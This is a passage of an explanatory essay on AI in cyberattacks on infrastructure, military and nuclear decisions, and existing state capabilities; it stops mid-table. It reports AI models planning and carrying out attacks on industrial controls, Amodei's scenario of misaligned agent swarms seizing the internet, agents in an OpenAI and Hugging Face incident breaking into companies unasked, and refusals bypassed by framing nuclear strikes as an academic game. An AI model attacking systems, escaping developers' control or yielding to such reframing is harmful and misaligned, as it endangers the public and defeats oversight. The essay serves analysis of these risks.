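In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a large test of how well AI models can plan attacks on industrial systems such as water treatment. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that it covered ten models and nearly 17,000 separate tests. In 2,520 of these, a model had to put together a complete plan of attack. The results varied enormously:

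| Models | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three best models | about 90% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

(An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it without the developer's supervision.)

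The models behind the 90% figure only made plans and did not attack anything. If carrying out a plan takes ten steps and each works nine times out of ten, all ten will work only about a third of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35). An agent can often retry a failed step, but on industrial equipment a failed attempt may raise an alarm or stop the machine. Frenos also gave the models information about their targets, which a real intruder would first have to obtain. Frenos sells protection against such attacks. It did not name the models, so outsiders can't easily check which of them did well.

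The test may have understated the danger. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said that the software guiding the models was fairly simple and that a better version could have improved their scores. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean low ability, since a model that refuses to help with an attack fails to produce a plan. Sabin points out that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service.

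Other tests have gone beyond planning. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). Starting from a foothold at the edge of a network, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services too, and a laboratory is simpler than a working plant. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a written plan because the models moved real equipment.

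In a smaller experiment, researchers at the security company Forescout asked Anthropic's Claude to adapt a known attack on one industrial controller to a different model of controller. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude succeeded after several hours but ended up ruining the device. That might be enough for a saboteur, but not for someone who wanted to control the plant, which is usually harder than damaging it.

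The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well AI models can attack two simulated networks. A full attack takes 32 steps on the first, a company's office network, and seven on the second, an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models completed more steps when they could use more computing power, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off. On the industrial network, however, even the newest models completed fewer than two of the seven steps on average.

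AISI's and Booz Allen's results are hard to compare because the two organizations tested different models on different targets. AISI has less reason to exaggerate, but the newest model it tested was eight months old when Booz Allen's results came out, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development. Together, the tests make it likely that the best models of late 2026 can get into some industrial systems and operate them. They provide little evidence of how often this would work against a well-defended utility.

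In all of these tests, a person chose the target and told the model to attack it. The tests measure capability, but an AI system would also need a reason to attack. The clearest case of AI agents breaking into systems without being asked is still the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, where the agents attacked software companies rather than power stations.

### Who is attacking now

The official warnings of late 2026 are about people who use AI. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were combining software designed to help companies test their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting any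 new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had made a similar argument three weeks earlier. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports Horne as saying that the danger came from old vulnerabilities that people had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find on a huge scale. Defenders can use AI to find them too. Horne noted that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. The chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in the agency's annual review, judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want. *Cyber chief* (2026),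 an NCSC announcement, warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

American agencies reported that such attacks were already under way. On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that since at least October, attackers had used AI against organisations around the world in several infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence; Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that a presidential order tells agencies to use the new term instead of the old one. That week CISA also said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations.

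An attacker can break into an infrastructure organisation without gaining control of the infrastructure. The FBI's notice describes intrusions that run from scouting a network to stealing data, and copying a water company's customer records doesn't give an attacker control of its pumps. Neither agency has announced that an AI-assisted attacker turned off a city's water or electricity.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies, including Monterrey's water utility, with extensive help from commercial AI models. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the intruder was looking for data to steal until it turned out that the utility's network was connected to its industrial systems. Claude identified these systems as a valuable target, and the intruder tried to reach them, possibly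 knowing nothing about waterworks. Until recently, such ignorance protected plants fairly well, because learning how they work takes years in the industry, but an AI model can now supply some of that knowledge in minutes.

Attackers who have the knowledge can do damage without AI, and states attacked power grids before language models could help them. In October 2026 somebody changed the defrost settings on refrigeration equipment at more than 700 shops in France. This caused fires, ruined equipment and spoiled food worth tens of millions of euros, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). France blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Researchers have since found that a group probably linked to that unit is running AI tools on its own servers, though they have not tied those servers to the attack on the shops.

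People in government and business expect more of this. For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders, from AI enthusiasts to people who want to shut it down. All of them expected constant and highly disruptive attacks on businesses and critical infrastructure over the next 18 months. Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, said it was managing its money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. These are forecasts, and the people making them talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

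VandeHei and Allen also report that most of the large outages of November 2026, which affected air travel, online banking and other services, seem to have come from organisations rushing to secure their systems against AI-assisted attacks. This rush apparently caused more disruption that month than the attacks did. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) describes a shift in American policy from preventing every attack to recovering quickly, which would help with both kinds of disruption.

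### Amodei's warning about swarms

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Dario Amodei (2026) worries about AI agents seizing infrastructure themselves, which none of these agencies described. Given how fast AI is improving, he fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a large group of hijacked computers under a single controller, which here would be the swarm itself. Amodei sees the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face as a small preview. He writes that the agents there sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They did little damage, but he argues that an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could have been catastrophic.

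Amodei, who runs an AI company, made this prediction while arguing that AI companies should slow down together. His motives are hard to judge, since a warning like this can make a product look impressive as well as dangerous. But the prediction is unusually easy to check, because the period he named runs from March to September 2027.

Many security specialists were unconvinced, and Sabin (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that Amodei had not shown how it would happen. Sabin adds that OpenAI had turned off some of the agents' safeguards for the test, so their behavior is weaker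 evidence of how publicly available models would act.

Dhamani's objection is stronger against the words "entire internet" than against the $200 billion in damage. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel pointed out to Sabin that a swarm would not need every network if it could get into a few companies whose software runs everywhere. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. One estimate put the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Damage of $200 billion would take about 37 accidents of that size, or one that lasted much longer because something kept undoing the repairs.

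Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected on more technical grounds that AI agents' need for computing power is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing, because a small program does the work on other people's machines. A swarm of AI agents needs large models, which require expensive chips. If the agents use a commercial model, the company that owns it can notice and cut them off. If they use an open model, somebody has to pay for the computing.

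AI systems' need for powerful chips does constrain them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which is more than six H100 chips can hold. Hijacked home routers and security cameras could pass on messages for a swarm of AI systems, but they couldn't run the models. Those would have to run in data centres, which have owners, electricity meters and off switches. But this constraint works only if somebody notices in time, and OpenAI took about two months to notice. It will also weaken as smaller models improve, since it is much harder to deny chips to a model that fits on one ordinary computer.

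The specialists have the stronger argument about the near future. People are already using AI tools to attack infrastructure organisations, in numbers that several governments have recorded, whereas the idea of a swarm of AI agents taking over large parts of the internet for its own purposes is extrapolated from one incident. Amodei's case depends on agents continuing to become more capable and to act against their developers' wishes more often. The industrial tests of 2026 support the first trend. If he is also right about the second, utilities would face intruders that don't have to be hired and can't be arrested, though these intruders would still have to exploit the same weaknesses that the NCSC has been asking utilities to fix for years.

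## Does AI in weapons and nuclear command make war more likely?

Armed forces have a stronger reason than most organisations to remove delays caused by human involvement, because an army that slows its machines down in battle may lose to one that doesn't. A water company, by contrast, can usually run its AI system more slowly without losing much.

### Why armed forces want speed

A missile that skims the sea at three times the speed of sound comes over a ship's horizon about 30 kilometres away and hits 30 seconds later. If a sailor takes 20 seconds to understand the warning and approve a shot, the ship's guns have ten seconds to destroy the missile. Navies have therefore used guns for decades that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically while a person watches and can switch them off.

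Speed also helps attackers, because information about a target goes out of date. A mobile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so an army that takes an hour to approve a strike will hit the site after the launcher has left. Military planners describe fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster keeps changing the situation before the other side has finished reacting.

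Suppose two rival armies each take ten minutes to approve a strike. One lets software choose the targets, which cuts the time to two minutes and lets it shoot first in most encounters, so the other does the same. Neither now has an advantage, but each has eight minutes less to notice a mistake. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, discussed this pressure to match a rival's speed with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He repeated a question from Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, about how the United States should respond if rivals hand decisions to machines and "their decisions are bad but they're faster".

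During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases, the system mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile, and the crew had very little time to question the identification.

### What AI does in armed forces now

Most military AI is used for tasks other than firing weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), P. W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, reports that American and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects and sort out which to strike. He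 writes that American forces alone hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes.

Many teams can review targets at once, so this pace doesn't prove that nobody checked them properly. But a report from an earlier war suggests that checks can be very brief. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that a machine decides who is a militant, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the people approving strikes had little chance of catching an error.

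With drones, the person often decides earlier. In Ukraine, a pilot can pick out a vehicle through a drone's camera and let software steer the last few hundred metres, because jamming tends to cut the radio link near the target. Once the link is gone, nobody can call off the strike if a child walks into view. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that this kind of software guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

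American policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new weapons that select and attack targets on their own, with exceptions for systems, such as a ship's gun, that defend a crewed position under human supervision. Those officials decide what level of human judgment is appropriate.

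### Could fast machines escalate a war by themselves?

Scharre's best-known worry is a "flash war", named after the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. In a 2018 article for *Foreign Policy*, excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2018), he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the stock market's circuit breakers.

To see how a flash war might start, imagine two countries whose armed drones patrol the same strait. A drone on one side switches on a targeting radar, and the other side's software treats this as an attack and fires. The first side's software then fires back. Whether the exchange grows depends on how strongly each side answers the other. If *r* is the number of shots fired in reply to each incoming shot, then

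shots in round *n* = shots in the opening round × *r*<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose the opening round has 100 shots. After 20 rounds, the exchange has died down to about one shot per round if *r* is 0.8, or grown to about 3,800 if *r* is 1.2. Speed doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines how long people have to intervene. Twenty rounds take nearly three weeks if each reply takes a day, and ten minutes if each takes 30 seconds.

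A flash war therefore needs machines on both sides with the authority to fire, rules that make them respond to each attack with a larger one, enough weapons within reach, and an exchange too quick for commanders to call off. If any one of these is missing, the fighting dies out, runs short of ammunition or pauses until a person acts. Guns that only shoot down missiles don't meet these conditions, because they don't attack anyone. The war with Iran came closer to meeting them. Singer cites a military analysis that called it a "90-second war" because American drones raced to find and destroy launchers before the launchers could fire. But people had started that war, and it went on for months.

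Nobody has yet seen a flash war, so the evidence for one is indirect. In a single wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published in 2020, people commanded forces with many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. An accident in March 2022 suggests that slower, human decisions can prevent escalation. India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake, and it flew over Pakistani territory for more than three minutes before it crashed. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. Software programmed to fire back at every missile would have done so within those three minutes, and India did not publicly admit its mistake until two days later.

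The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants armed forces to learn from the safeguards that financial regulators introduced after 2010. An army can do this alone, for example by limiting how many weapons an automatic system may fire before a person has to approve more. That would lower *r* whatever the enemy did. A halt on both sides is much harder to arrange, because no authority can force two armies to stop.

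Machines can also make a crisis easier to contain. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That decision would have been harder if a pilot had died. But governments may send drones where they wouldn't risk a pilot, which creates more incidents to contain. It is unclear which effect is larger, but neither depends much on how fast the drone processes information.

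### The minutes before a nuclear decision

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute. Ground radars can confirm the attack only later, when the missiles rise above the radars' horizon. Officers compare the satellite and radar data and judge whether the warning is real. The president, who alone can order an American nuclear strike, then hears the options and chooses. Singer puts the traditional time for checking a warning and weighing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. The president gets only part of that time, and Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes.

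A leader's deadline for responding depends on policy as well as on how fast missiles fly. An incoming attack could destroy missiles in their silos, so a leader who wants to use them has to launch before it lands. A leader willing to retaliate later, with submarines that survive, can wait to see whether any warheads explode. Faster analysis is therefore only one way to relieve the pressure on a leader.

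The most famous false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow. According to Rodriguez, the warning system showed five American missiles on their way, and protocol required Petrov to report an attack to his superiors. He reported a malfunction instead, because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket engines.

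No one can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as some accounts claim. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have shared his doubts. But US-Soviet relations were unusually bad that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. A confirmed warning would have left Soviet leaders only minutes to judge it.

A simple program that passed on every launch the satellites detected would have reported an attack. A better one might have waited for radar data, as Petrov did. It would have been much harder to program a system in advance to recognise that five missiles made no sense as an opening attack. Human judgement didn't guarantee the right answer either. Petrov later said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, trained to obey, would probably have reported the launch.

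### Twenty-one simulated crises

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, an experiment on how language models behave in nuclear crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

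On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be different. They had 30 actions to choose from:

- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender;
- a return to the positions held before the crisis;
- eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps;
- ten nuclear steps, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to destroying the enemy's capital and cities.

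The program showed the models only descriptions of these actions and gave each action a hidden score, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

| Model | Signalled possible nuclear use | Reached the level of a battlefield nuclear strike | Threatened cities or went further | All-out nuclear war |
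|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of each model's games. No model ever made a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear move, the other side chose a milder action on its next turn only 25% of the time.

The last column includes accidents as well as deliberate choices. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear move with one up to three steps more extreme, and this happened at least once in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. It had chosen a campaign of battlefield strikes in one game and a final warning in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. Because accidents could only make a move more extreme, they raised the totals.

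Payne's paper uses the 95% figure that news reports made famous in two ways. In one passage it is the share of games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, and in another it is the share with "tactical nuclear use", meaning strikes on the battlefield. King's College London used the first version in its headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The second version spread further, helped by articles such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), in which Payne described nuclear use as near-universal. Both versions can be correct, because each amounts to 20 games out of 21.

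The 95% figure is the share of games with at least one action counted as nuclear use. It doesn't mean that the models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time, although Singer's essay describes the result in almost those words. An average game had about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision had a 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, 95% of games would include at least one. The figure also counts every action that scored at least as high as a limited strike, and two of those actions only threatened the enemy's cities. The players may therefore have made threats without using a nuclear weapon in some of the 20 games.

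The effect of deadlines is more worrying than the 95% figure. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every open-ended game against both rivals, partly because its restraint became predictable to them. When the scenario set a final turn and it was losing, it escalated sharply and won 75% of those games. Real nuclear crises have deadlines, so a model that seems cautious in ordinary tests may be less cautious in a real crisis.

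### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

Payne also told the players plainly what was at stake. In one scenario, the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate", while failure to act first meant certain destruction. In another, a leader who lost faced prison or execution. Such instructions, together with a scoring rule that rewarded escalation, might lead many human players to use nuclear weapons too, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

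Dustin League and William Dawson, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, got a different result by changing the game. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), describes three versions of a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, played by AI. The players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. In the first version, they were given no goals and avoided war, though they made some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received extra battlefield nuclear weapons, and both sides again found ways to avoid war. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were launched.

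This suggests that the goal caused the escalation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: it allowed free moves and assigned no goals. They don't know which difference mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame the training text, because books about nuclear strategy contain far more about threats than about backing down. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred games with one model could separate these explanations, which should not be expensive.

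Older simulations produced mixed results. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports that all five models in an earlier wargame escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that some used nuclear weapons. Other simulations, described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, more often ended in stalemate or bargaining, and any nuclear strikes were limited to military targets.

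The wording of a question can matter as much as which model answers it. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presents the decision as a move in an academic game. All nine models then take part. Choosing a strike in a game may not show that a model would choose one in a real crisis. But the refusals offer little reassurance if an officer can get past them by describing a real crisis as an exercise.

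These experiments are better evidence about what language models might advise in a crisis than about whether they would launch nuclear weapons. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. But a planner might still ask one for options, and its first suggestion could shape the discussion. Simulations with only AI players cannot measure how often a leader would accept such advice. Newer models have also replaced the three that Payne tested.

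### Singer's case for worrying about people

Singer argues that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war, but will not start one itself. He gives several reasons why no government will let a machine decide to launch. Nobody has data from nuclear wars to train it on, and an enemy might trick it with false inputs. Political leaders trust their own judgement and won't give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military to suppliers found none for nuclear decisions.

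He adds that armed forces have little use for AI in choosing nuclear targets. AI helps to find a launcher hidden among many moving objects. But nuclear weapons are for large targets, which armies can find without AI and which planners mostly chose long ago.

He is probably right about the near future, but leaders have been more willing to give up this decision than he suggests. President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could send launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. Both governments feared that a surprise attack would leave nobody able to retaliate, and shorter warning times would make that fear worse.

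A leader might also want to give up control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In earlier experiments, they found that a threat may be more believable when an automated system would carry it out, because nobody can back down at the last moment. Being unable to back down would also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

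Singer ranks three other dangers above an AI launch. One is an arms race in which each side believes that falling behind in AI means losing for good. Countries have lived with fewer battleships or missiles than their rivals, but he thinks leaders would not accept a similar gap in AI. The second is miscalculation. Fake images have already misled heads of state, and governments can't count an enemy's AI capabilities as they can count ships. The third is the belief, which many people now hold, that AI favours the attacker. Generals believed the same about railways and fast-firing artillery before the First World War, which encouraged them to move quickly, and the war then became a stalemate in the trenches.

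Singer's third danger is speed, mainly of events rather than of thought. Hypersonic gliders such as Russia's Avangard can manoeuvre around radars and get much closer before the radars detect them. He writes that this could leave less than ten minutes for a decision. The claim is strongest for countries that rely on ground radar. It is weaker for the United States, whose satellites can detect the rocket that launches a glider, just as they can detect any other large missile. The link to AI is also rather loose, since Russia put Avangard into service in 2019 and a glider with simple guidance software would arrive just as soon.

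Miscalculation seems the best supported of the three, because leaders have been acting on bad information since long before AI, and AI makes false information easier to produce. It can happen even when AI is slow and has no control over weapons, but speed makes it more likely by leaving less time to find out that a report is false.

### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

AI might help officers recognise false alarms by comparing satellite images, radar tracks and weather faster than they can. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year, and a real attack comes once a century. Then only one alarm in 101 is real. If AI eliminates nine out of ten false alarms, one in 11 is real. Most alarms would still be false, but officers who rarely saw an alarm might be more likely to trust it. Petrov doubted his system partly because he knew it was unreliable.

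Faster analysis could also give a leader more time to decide. If officers need five minutes to assess a warning and AI cuts this to one, the leader could have ten minutes instead of six. This works only if the armed forces give the four minutes saved to the leader instead of using them to launch sooner.

Better sensors can make war more likely by exposing the other side's missiles. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that enough will survive a first strike. If AI helps an enemy find them, their owner may feel forced to use them early. Edward Geist of RAND told the World Economic Forum (2018) that new AI capabilities might make people think they will lose "if they hesitate". They might think so even if the AI couldn't find the missiles.

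For now, AI has only a modest role in nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp write that it is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on tasks such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, however, warns that AI is entering nuclear systems before the safeguards are ready, and calls for every nuclear-armed country to review how those systems could fail. These views are compatible because nuclear forces use a great deal of software besides the systems that carry launch orders.

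### What governments have promised

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had publicly agreed to this. According to Singer, an American defence law for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop.

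Singer thinks Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would have considered doing anything else. Scharre and Depp, who had called for such an agreement, call it a valuable first step that leaves much to be done. Both views are reasonable, since a promise that is easy to make today might restrain a later leader who is more tempted to break it.

None of these promises is a treaty. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, notes that governments have found it easy to say they won't let AI launch nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to this. Other nuclear agreements are also in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and in May a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended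 without agreement.

Perry World House nevertheless thinks that AI may be one of the more promising subjects for nuclear talks, because governments already worry about it. It argues that an agreement could stay relevant for years even though AI changes fast, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Checking compliance would be difficult, however. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell a command system that waits for a person's approval from one that doesn't.

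The joint statement is also narrower than the American promise, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would allow either country to use a machine to judge whether a warning is real, which was Petrov's job.

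## Do powerful people and institutions already have the same capabilities?

Nine governments own all of the world's nuclear weapons. They had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a yearly count published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). People built these weapons without AI, and people would have to order their use.

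People often cite facts like these in reply to the argument about speed and power, but they can mean different things. Some mean that AI adds no capability that people don't already have. Others mean that the argument proves too much, since companies also outperform individuals and have not taken over the world. Still others claim that people with AI tools will keep up with AI agents, so the agents will never get far enough ahead to be dangerous.

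### What governments and companies control

Russia and the United States have almost 86% of the warheads:

| Country | Warheads | Deployed | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 1,796 | 1949 |
| United States | 5,042 | 1,770 | 1945 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 1964 |
| France | 370 | 280 | 1960 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 1952 |
| India | 190 | 12 | 1974 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 1998 |
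| Israel | 90 | 0 | none confirmed |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 2006 |

"Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them are on high alert, nearly all Russian or American. About 2,440 of the total are retired weapons waiting to be dismantled. All of these figures are estimates, and accurate estimates are getting harder to make. Outsiders could check their numbers against official declarations under the New START treaty until it expired in February 2026.

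Governments have also shown that they can turn off another country's electricity. On 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three regional power companies in Ukraine within half an hour of one another, and about 225,000 customers lost power. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which is based on interviews with the companies' staff, several people outside the companies opened circuit breakers by remote control, probably with stolen passwords. They then erased files and disabled equipment at substations, apparently to slow repairs.

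A year later, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv for more than an hour. The lost power was about a fifth of the city's consumption, according to CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, a case study from a NATO-affiliated research centre. The security company Dragos thought this might have been only a trial run, because the attackers had not used all of their software's capabilities.

In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six current and former Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers* describes these as the first reported attacks with destructive software on the control systems of civilian infrastructure. The charges also covered NotPetya, a 2017 computer worm that spread from Ukraine around the world and cost just three American victims nearly $1 billion.

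In February 2024, American agencies described the methods of a Chinese state hacking group they call Volt Typhoon in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. It collected passwords and otherwise did very little. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen passwords outside office hours to avoid suspicion. The agencies concluded that China wanted to be able to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or a war. In one confirmed case, the group had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

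Even states' cyberattacks don't always succeed. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit about 30 wind and solar installations in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to nearly 500,000 people. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they disrupted communications but failed to interrupt the electricity or the heat. Poland's national cyber response team, CERT Polska, linked the attack to Russia's security service, the FSB. In August, after investigating for more than three months, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also targeted a second heating plant.

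Companies have a different kind of power, because they own much of the equipment everyone else depends on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud computing. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banking, messaging and shopping services in many countries for much of a day. SpaceX's Starlink network has more working satellites than all other operators combined. In 2022 Elon Musk, the businessman who controls SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's coverage to Sevastopol, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian warships with sea drones. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

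### Does AI add a capability that people lack?

So far, AI has added little to what people could already do with weapons or against infrastructure. People have had nuclear weapons since 1945 and have attacked power grids since at least 2015. The NotPetya malware could bring down an entire network in seconds without AI. Britain's cyber agency found that the AI-assisted attacks of late 2026 were faster and cheaper than earlier ones but not new in kind.

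However, not everyone has these capabilities. The attacks on Ukraine required a military intelligence unit, and Volt Typhoon required years of work by people on a state's payroll. If AI enabled five criminals to do the same, an existing capability would spread to new people. An AI system that acted on its own aims would be another new actor.

The reply also works only if the danger from powerful people is acceptable, and many who study that danger think it isn't. Matt Korda, one of the two researchers who count the warheads, doubts that leaders in the more authoritarian nuclear states will get accurate information in a crisis. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), he adds that we can't assume "they will act rationally during periods of heightened tension". If he is right, being no worse than a nuclear-armed government is a low standard for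 a new technology.

A small calculation shows how new actors add to an existing danger. Suppose that each actor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that the actors are independent of one another. The chance that a given actor causes none is 0.999, so the chance that at least one of *n* actors causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

| Number of actors | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
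|---|---|---|
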